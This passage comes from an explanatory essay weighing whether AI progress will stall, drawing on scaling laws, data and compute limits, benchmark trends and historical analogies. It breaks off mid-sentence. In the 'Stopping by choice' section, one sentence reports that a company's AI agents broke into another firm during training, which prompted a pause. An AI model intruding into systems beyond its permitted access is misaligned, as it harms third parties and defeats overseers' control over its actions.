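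The models did worse than LeCun's formula would suggest for such an easy task, because their error rate rose as they went on instead of staying constant. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and making the models larger didn't fix this.

Reasoning models did not have that problem. Given many additions in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 exceeded 2,100.

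The formula also assumes that a model never fixes its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, and the number of steps it can complete with even odds of success rises from 69 to 693. Models do catch some errors, though far from nine in ten on hard problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at answers that contained at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward working step by step, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary ones. But they did so only 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles, and ordinary models recovered better on one test of logic. An agent that can run its code has an easier job, because error messages help it find its mistakes.

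METR's time horizons give another way to check the constant error rate. Its initial estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Suppose the chance of a fatal error were the same for every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of

289 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 93 minutes,

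more than three times the figure METR found. Or one can start from the short tasks. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at 27 minutes should succeed only about 9% of the time at 289 minutes, and METR's estimate is 50%. So Claude Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than the formula predicts from its results on long ones, and much better on long tasks than its results on short ones would suggest.

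Self-correction could produce this pattern, but so could differences between tasks. If a model nearly always succeeds at some kinds of task and nearly always fails at others, whatever their length, its average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 nearly always succeeded at a third of tasks and nearly always failed at another third, which suggests that differences between tasks explain much of the pattern. METR's figures also come from a fitted curve, which has a different shape from LeCun's. The figures are enough to reject a single constant error rate for all tasks, but they don't show how often the model repaired its own mistakes.

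### ARC-AGI and learning from a few examples

A critic could accept all of this and say that puzzles and long sums don't test generality. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because enough training data can give a program almost any skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a child who picks up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes may be far more intelligent than a program that plays superb chess after a hundred million games.

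Chollet designed a test around this idea, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the test-taker into small interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the contest built around the test, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities ARC-AGI-3 requires.

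The scores below are from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, except for the 77%, which Google announced. The foundation announced the December 2024 result jointly with OpenAI.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 3% (o3, April 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
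| ARC-AGI-3, neutral harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet calling o3's result on the first version "a genuine breakthrough", but argues that o3 was not AGI. The comparison with earlier scores was not fair. The top three entries in the 2024 contest averaged 44.5%, but o3 had vastly more computing power than they did, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). That paper also mentions about 10,000 evaluations over four years of contests, enough for entrants to fit their programs to the test. The cost has since fallen a great deal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got its 98% for about 52 cents a task.

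The low starting scores on each new version are the best evidence for Chollet's view. If o3 had learned to work out unfamiliar rules in general, its score shouldn't have dropped to under 3% when the rules got harder, since people could still solve the puzzles. Its ability was in some way narrower than its first score suggested. But later models improved on the second version, and on the third, which looks nothing like the other two. Scores keep rising on tests designed specifically to show that models can't generalise further, which makes that claim hard to maintain.

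These scores depend on how many actions a model takes as well as which levels it completes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a level as the square of the test-taker's efficiency compared with a human. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. A model that completed every level but took 14 times as many actions as a person would score about 0.5%, the same as the best model in March 2026. So the early score doesn't show that models could do almost nothing, and part of the later rise may come from models taking fewer unnecessary actions. Chollet still counts that as progress, because he wants to measure efficiency.

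The specialised harness that gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7%, Astra's score without that harness, as the one to compare with other models. Scores without the harness rose from 0.5% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and then to Astra's 62.7%. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that much of its remaining trouble was in keeping track of what it had already seen, which better software could fix. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, and a fourth version of the test would be a good way to find out how much that helped.

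### What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet think is missing

LeCun's main complaint is that language models lack a good world model, an internal model of how a situation will change and how one's own actions would affect it. People and animals learn this largely by watching and acting, and he thinks text leaves out too much of what they learn. His alternative learns from video and other sensory data, and predicts a simplified description of what comes next instead of every detail.

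Some of the results above count against a strong version of this claim. A model can't do well in an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 environment without forming some idea of how that environment works. But those environments are small and tidy compared with a kitchen or a building site, so success in them is only weak evidence about whether text is enough to learn about the physical world.

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases far from it. Apple's River Crossing result fits that view. He wants to add explicit rules to networks, and such rules would apply equally well to a Tower of Hanoi with 3 disks or 300. A language model that writes and runs a program loosely combines the two, and this approach solved the 15-disk puzzle that the same models couldn't write out move by move. Marcus can fairly claim this as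 support, but it is also an example of AI getting better.

Chollet thinks the gap is in learning itself. He proposes that systems search for short programs that explain a new task, with neural networks guiding the search. A related gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once a company releases it, so it loses what it picks up in one conversation unless the harness saves it as notes. This forgetting may be one reason agents do worse in real workplaces than on benchmarks, where tasks don't depend on earlier ones.

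These are arguments for the method-limit claim. The one about continual learning seems the strongest, because current systems plainly do it badly and the argument doesn't depend on any particular puzzle. All three men think AI can improve, and each proposes a way to improve it. If any of those proposals works, the strict ceiling claim is false.

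## Will data, computing power or money run out?

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet all want better methods. But for most of the past decade, AI companies improved their models mainly by using larger networks, more text and more chips. The strongest practical argument that progress will stall is that each further step requires many times more resources than the last, while text, electricity and investors' money are finite.

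In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the gains have been steady, but points out that they come from exponentially increasing inputs, which "can't continue forever". He thinks that adding chips is already becoming less effective for pretraining, and that the same will soon happen with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### The scaling law

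Ord's argument draws on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In an early one, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the prediction error shrinks towards zero as networks and training grow. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and it has a floor:

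L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. N is the number of parameters, the network's internal numbers, and D is the number of pieces of training text.

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since even the best possible predictor would sometimes guess a writer's next word wrong. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the limited text. The sum of the last two terms is the reducible error.

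The original constants, which *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) reprints, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times the computing power. The table starts from a model the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test its findings.

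| | Starting model | Ten times larger, ten times the text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Pieces of text (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Error from limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible error | about 0.25 | about 0.12 |
| Total error (L) | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the reducible error in half, but the total error by only about 6%. The typical probability the model gives to the right piece rises from 14% to 16%, and under this formula even a perfect model would reach only 18%. The formula has no point at which progress stops, but progress becomes extremely expensive, because halving the reducible error again would take another hundredfold increase, or ten thousand times the original computing power.

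Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the 2022 paper's plots and found that the formula's published constants didn't fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had biased the predictions. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Hoffmann's team would have needed more than 600,000 experiments to justify them, and it probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with the 2022 paper's two other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the 2022 paper's practical advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training text.

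*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to different text, with both exponents at about 0.353. With those exponents, the tenfold step removes 56% of the reducible error, so the estimate of roughly half holds for this text too. Long-range forecasts are less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and shows that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly predicts held-out training runs better than the 2022 formula, which is therefore better treated as an approximation than as a law of nature.

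### Why a small fall in error can matter

Ord is right that the returns look terrible when measured by prediction error. But people buy language models to do useful work, and prediction error is only loosely related to how well they do it.

Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 pieces long, and all are routine except ten decisions that have to be right. A better model has a 90% chance of getting each decision right, up from 50%, but is no better at the rest. Its average error falls by only 0.006, but its chance of getting all ten decisions right rises from 0.1% to 35%.

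A model's error can also fall without its users noticing any improvement, for example when it gets better at guessing which spelling or greeting a writer will use. The scaling law is therefore not enough to predict how much more capable a model would become with another hundredfold increase in scale. The rise in benchmark scores since 2023 is better evidence, because those scores measure what models can do.

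### Public text

The formula is more useful for showing what happens if only one input runs out. If the starting model in the table had unlimited parameters but no additional text, its reducible error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, a smaller drop than the tenfold step achieves. This is a serious problem because text is the input that companies can't simply buy more of.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes a training set of about 10 trillion words, equivalent to around 100 million books. A training set ten times larger would be equivalent to about a billion books, but in 2010 Google estimated that only about 130 million different books existed. Most training text comes from web pages, but the supply of those is limited too.

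*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if current trends continue, models will train on roughly all public human text between 2026 and 2032, a period that has already begun. It could happen slightly earlier if companies overtrain, which means giving a small network more text than the formula recommends so that it is cheaper to run afterwards.

Running out of text in this sense means that a company has used all the existing text and can't add more at the old rate. It can still reuse what it has. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but the benefit fades after that. Villalobos and colleagues suggest transferring what models learn from other kinds of data, such as images, and getting models to learn more from each page.

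A new design may not reduce the need for text. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage gradually, whereas ordinary models write one piece at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models improve along a similar curve to ordinary models, but do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the 2022 advice calls for at the same computing budget.

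### Synthetic data and model collapse

The other option is synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. People who expect a stall often reply that AI trained on AI output gets worse, an effect called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

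This happens because rare things drop out of the training data. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor can't learn the fact or pass it on to later generations.

But Shumailov and colleagues discarded most or all of the human text in each round of this experiment, which no sensible company would do. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation's synthetic data is added to the old data. They found that the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original level, however many generations follow. If each generation's data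 replaces the previous data instead, the error grows without limit.

To improve a model rather than just avoid collapse, the new data has to contain information the model doesn't already have, and checking the model's answers can provide it. If a model attempts a programming problem a hundred times and three attempts pass the tests, the tests have added information by picking out those three. A company can generate problems of this kind for as long as it can pay for the chips.

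This training is inefficient, though. Pretraining corrects the network at every piece of text, while a long attempt at a problem may yield only a single verdict of right or wrong. That verdict carries at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time, and only about 0.08 bits on average when it succeeds 1% of the time. This training also works only where a program can check the answer, and agents still do badly at work that takes judgement. So synthetic data probably removes the data limit for mathematics and programming but leaves much of it in place elsewhere.

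### Chips and electricity

According to reports that the Stanford Emerging Technology Review cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about 100 days, and the chips cost $10,000 each. That makes $250 million for the chips. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so together they needed about 10 megawatts. A rough calculation shows what two further hundredfold steps would take, if a company used the same chips for the same number of days:

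| Computing power | A100 chips | Cost of chips | Power for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 | $250 million | 10 megawatts |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 2.5 million | $25 billion | 1 gigawatt |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 250 million | $2.5 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The first step is within reach. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest operating AI data centre, and its chips are far more efficient than the A100. The second step would take roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. Better chips would lower all these figures, but they would have to be many times better to make the second step affordable.

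Computing capacity is still growing fast, by 2.6 times a year as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in a little under five years. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also expect large increases in data centre capacity by 2030. But companies can build data centres only if people let them, and Constantin reports that in November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

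### Spending and revenue

Money is probably the resource that could run out fastest, because investors can change their minds within weeks. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to a September Axios report that relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. If the reports are right, the two companies together bring in about $135 billion a year.

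These amounts aren't directly comparable, because some of the spending is for ordinary cloud services, the four companies also sell AI of their own, and the equipment lasts several years. If it lasts five years, writing off one year's purchases costs about $145 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. That is close to the revenue of the two AI companies. But if the four keep spending at this rate for five years, the write-offs will reach $725 billion a year, and revenue will have to grow much larger to cover them.

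There is little reassurance in the wider economy so far. Quartz reports a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI has added practically nothing, 0.01 percentage points, to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

Demand for AI, however, appears to be growing. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools were free or nearly free, so companies collected little of this value. Businesses also want the better models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. These are the seller's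 own figures and they count requests, not profits, but they suggest that customers still want more capable models.

A financial crash is still possible, because investors could lose a great deal of money on a technology that works if they build too much of it too early. Companies would then cancel data centres and progress would slow, though they would still own the chips they had already bought.

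### What the Stanford panel expects to replace scaling

Stanford's twelve-member AI100 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, covered many of these worries in its report *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, published on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) lists the report's twelve takeaways in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but warns that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Inference-time compute is the calculation a model does while someone is using it. On money, the panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

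The panel is also counting on smarter algorithms and smaller models, and it doesn't expect a halt. Its last takeaway is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. In *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the report, Stanford HAI also asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Because experts have been too pessimistic about scaling before, the panel's view of it should be treated with some caution.

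Sara Hooker, a member of the panel who used to run the research lab at the AI company Cohere, goes further. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that computing power is a poor and increasingly unreliable guide to performance. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released the year before. This is partly because Meta used much more text, about 15 trillion pieces compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Even so, by the 6ND rule, the smaller model took only about a fifth of the computing power to train.

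Hooker and Ord agree that companies can't keep multiplying their chips. Ord suspects that the growth in inputs has hidden basic flaws in how models learn, so progress may look much worse once that growth slows. Hooker's example suggests that developers could do much more with the chips they already have. Both could be right, and neither view supports the strict ceiling claim.

Of the panel's replacements, longer reasoning is the weakest way around the limit on computing power, because it uses computing power too. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for a long chain of thought each time someone asks a question. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any given amount of reasoning. Longer reasoning makes a well-trained model more capable,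 but it doesn't fully replace training.

### Progress with no new chips

Better algorithms are the more important replacement, and it's possible to estimate roughly what they would add on their own. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months, as in the Epoch AI estimate that Raffel cites, a fixed set of chips would do the work of one 2.8 times as large after a year. It would take

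8 × log₂ 100 ≈ 53 months

to gain the equivalent of a hundredfold increase, the step that halves the reducible error. So with no new chips at all, that step would take about four and a half years.

One can translate this into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose top score has lately risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose the score depends on the logarithm of effective computing power, meaning the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Chips contributed a factor of 2.6 a year and algorithms a factor of 2.8. The share due to algorithms is then

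ln 2.8 / (ln 2.8 + ln 2.6) ≈ 0.52,

or about 7 points a year. Epoch's margin of error for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which gives anything from 5 to 9 points. At 7 points a year, a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years. It actually took under two and a half.

I'd treat this as an optimistic estimate.

The largest training runs have probably grown faster than the total supply of chips, in which case algorithms account for a smaller share of recent progress. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. And some past improvements helped mainly because models were growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that much of the measured gain came from changes such as the switch to transformers, which help large models far more than small ones. With no new chips, progress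 might continue at a third of its recent pace instead of half.

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling even faster than training is becoming more efficient. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that it has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Cheaper chips account for some of this. A lower price for an old level of performance doesn't by itself raise the highest level, but users can spend the savings on more attempts or longer reasoning, which often raises it.

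AI may also speed up the search for better algorithms. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The median answer to a separate question about staff was 40% of the team. Researchers may overrate tools they enjoy using, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer. The tools are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026. If the answers are even roughly right, AI help can make up for a moderate shortage of chips, though researchers would still need some to run experiments on. Naam's figures on real research work also suggest that the help will grow more slowly than benchmark trends imply.

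### Stopping by choice

AI could also stop improving for a while because people decide to stop it. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

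On a chart of the best available model, a pause like this looks the same as a technical limit. But companies that had reached a limit would be spending more on training and research without getting better models, whereas companies that pause leave chips idle or hold back a model that already works. The votes against data centres are also a choice, though not one the companies made. A government could turn such choices into a ban lasting decades, which would keep AI from advancing even though engineers knew how to build the next system.

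## What can past trends and other technologies tell us about a coming stop?

Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, although engineers knew how to build faster ones. Raffel took his comparison between language models and the 747 from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who told the story in Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). It is probably the sceptics' best analogy, because the rise in airliner speeds looked as dependable before it stopped as AI progress does now.

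By Cegłowski's figures, a 1920s airliner flew at 170 kilometres an hour, the DC-3 of the 1930s at 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480, and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000. Speeds doubled about every twelve years. At that rate, the airliners of 2014 would have flown at over 25,000 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of a satellite. The Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner of that year, flies at about 900.

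### What stopped planes, processors and Moon landings

Boeing's planned supersonic airliner would have flown at about 2,900 kilometres an hour. Military aircraft did reach three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers for 25 years. Cegłowski blames the failure of supersonic travel on noise, the cost of fuel and materials, damage to the ozone layer, and weak demand, since few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He isn't an aviation historian, so his list may be incomplete.

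Some of this was visible beforehand. In 1964 the US Air Force flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months and learned that the noise bothered people, more than five years before the 747 carried its first passengers. Engineers also understood air resistance. It was much harder to know how much passengers would pay to save three hours.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped rising around 2005 because of heat. Intel had been working on a 7-gigahertz chip that gave off 150 watts. A chip's power use is roughly

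P = C × V² × f,

where C is the electrical capacitance it switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. While each new generation ran at a lower voltage, engineers could raise f without making the chip much hotter, but a transistor needs some minimum voltage to work reliably. Engineers had known the formula for decades. Intel still started on the 7-gigahertz chip, so even people who know about a barrier can misjudge when they will reach it.

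Clock speeds had stopped climbing by 2005, but computers had not reached their limit. Intel responded by putting several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Companies now train AI on thousands of chips working in parallel.

Carlini also cites the US space programme, which ran short of money. NASA started in 1958 with 0.1% of the federal budget, and its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. If its funding had kept growing tenfold every three years, NASA would have needed the whole federal budget by 1967. People could have calculated that this growth had to end, but not that NASA's share would halve within another five years.

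AI spending has the same problem. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows about fivefold a year, and leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI spent roughly $10 billion on training. After three more years at that rate, training would cost $1.25 trillion. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, but better algorithms could still improve AI on a flat budget.

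### Does AI have a barrier like these?

People who think language models have a limit often compare them to a tower built to reach the Moon. A taller tower or a hot air balloon gets closer, but only a rocket can make the trip. Carlini used to find this persuasive. He now objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, while nobody has found such a law for language models. Critics instead name things they think the models will never do. Carlini did this himself around 2021, when he was fairly sure that a network trained to predict the next word couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

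Even a real physical limit may apply to only one component. Nobody could fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors replaced the tubes and computers kept improving. Carlini still expects something fundamental to stop language models from improving exponentially, though he admits he has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

AI progress could stall even though no known scientific law limits it. Airliner speeds levelled off at 900 kilometres an hour because of cost, and AI could stall for similar reasons. The likely causes are already visible in the limits on text, electricity and investors' patience. But none of these histories is a precedent for the strict ceiling claim, since better machines were still possible in every case.

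### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Sceptics also have an argument that doesn't depend on finding a particular barrier. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Growth that slows smoothly as it nears a limit often follows a logistic curve, or S-curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is halfway up and stops getting steeper. The early part looks almost exactly like an exponential. If someone fits an exponential to that part and extends it, the forecast is too high by a factor of

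1 / (1 − y/K).

The projection is only about 11% too high when the true curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and it isn't double the true value until the curve has reached half its ceiling.

The table applies this to time horizons. It compares endless exponential growth with two S-curves that start out the same. If the horizon doubles every four months at first, each row comes about 13 months after the one above.

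| No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 hours | 0.99 hours |
| 10 hours | 9.9 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 100 hours | 91 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 91 hours |

The three curves differ by less than 10% in the second row. METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for newer models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but measurements of this kind would still be too imprecise to distinguish the three curves at that stage. Thirteen months later, one of the curves would be at half the level of the exponential.

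In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton School, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. The best models at that time had horizons of under two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of less than four hours. METR's central estimate was already 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the paper's data, and about 12 hours for the next version.

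The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that new models released on the same day as Ge and colleagues' preprint effectively debunked it. That is a little unfair, because Ge and colleagues presented their curve as an alternative to METR's, not as a forecast, and called continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledged that their comparison of fits wasn't fair. They had fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so the few longest ones mattered most, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms.

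Their more elaborate model multiplies an S-curve for base models by another for reasoning. It roughly matches METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of one working week is also evidence against this model, though the figure is second-hand and comes from newer tasks.

Several curves fit the same data, which makes the trend hard to extrapolate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried four curves, including one with a ceiling, and they fitted about equally well. With exponential growth, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month by September 2028. With accelerating growth, it would reach that point by November 2027, and on the curve with a ceiling it almost never gets there.

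Forecasters have often predicted a levelling-off too early. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander mentions the World Energy Outlook, which predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would flatten, and United Nations projections that birth rates would soon stop falling. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* adds early COVID reports that treated 300 cases outside China as too few to worry about. But these examples were chosen to make a point, and airliners and the space programme would support the opposite one. COVID forecasters also understood how a virus spreads, and the same essay concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI.

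### When one method takes over from another

A long trend can also consist of several S-curves. Alexander describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology. Each improved until it reached its limit, and each except the last was then replaced by a better one. The last stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and no government or company was willing to pay for a successor.

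Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that AI companies will find successors more easily: if scaling hits a wall, they will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and growth will then resume from where it stopped. Reasoning models are a good precedent, since they took over when larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results.

Ge and colleagues agree that new methods have kept the trend going, but see no guarantee that more will follow. They prove that if several equally fast S-curves multiply together and start at regular intervals, the combined growth rate falls as each one levels off, and growth ends once the last one has. The actual growth rate rose in 2024, so reasoning can't have been another equal step in such a series. They are still right that one successful replacement doesn't show there will always be another.

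### Exponential on one scale, straight on another

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends partly on how one measures it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their original scale, the best models improved in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that a model's score C predicts its METR time horizon fairly well:

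time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The table starts from GPT-4's score and adds 0.55 a year.

| | Score | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| One year later | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| Two years later | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| Three years later | 3.25 | 28 hours |

The index rises by the same amount each year, while the horizon for the same models grows by 25 minutes in the first year and a whole day in the third.

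Neither the time horizon nor the index is the true scale of progress. If every extra hour of horizon represented the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to the next version, from about 5 hours to 12, would have been larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe. Equal steps on the index aren't necessarily equal gains in usefulness either, because a small improvement may make a model reliable enough for a job.

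Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend so far, but they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. The curve could bend up or down because of how hard the longer tasks are, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

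Scores on a test with a maximum, such as FrontierMath, level off near the top even if AI keeps improving. But if AI stopped improving entirely, scores would stay flat on any scale with room left at the top. This makes the strict ceiling claim easier to test than claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### Gott's argument from duration

We can also estimate when AI progress will stop using only how long it has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument of this kind in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that his visit probably came at no special moment in the wall's history. That gave a 50% chance that he had arrived in the middle half of its lifetime, in which case it would last between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

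Suppose AI progress has lasted T years, and that today is a random moment in its total lifetime. The chance that it ends within the next t years is then

t / (T + t).

One common starting date is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. T is then 14 years, so the chance that progress ends within a year is 1/15, or about 7%, and the chance that it lasts at least another 14 years is 50%. The 95% range is wide, from about four months to 546 years, because the argument uses so little information.

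The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from 2019, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, and gets a 22% chance of an end within two years.

| Counted from | Years so far | End within one year | End within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that launched the field | 70 | 1% | 7% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 7% | 26% |
| 2019, Alexander's starting date | 7 | 13% | 42% |
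| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 33% | 71% |

These rows describe different things. If reasoning models stopped improving, the longer trend that began in 2012 could continue with another method. The count from 1956 already includes periods when progress largely stalled and funding dried up, so only something much worse than a pause would count as an "end" in that row.

Another objection concerns the prior, meaning what one believes about the lifetimes of such trends before looking at this one. Gott's formula amounts to treating a total lifetime of 1 to 10 years as no more or less likely than one of 10 to 100 years, or 100 to 1,000. Someone who has studied other technologies may think that trends like this never last more than 20 years. If every lifetime up to 20 years is equally likely and none is longer, the chance of an end within a year becomes

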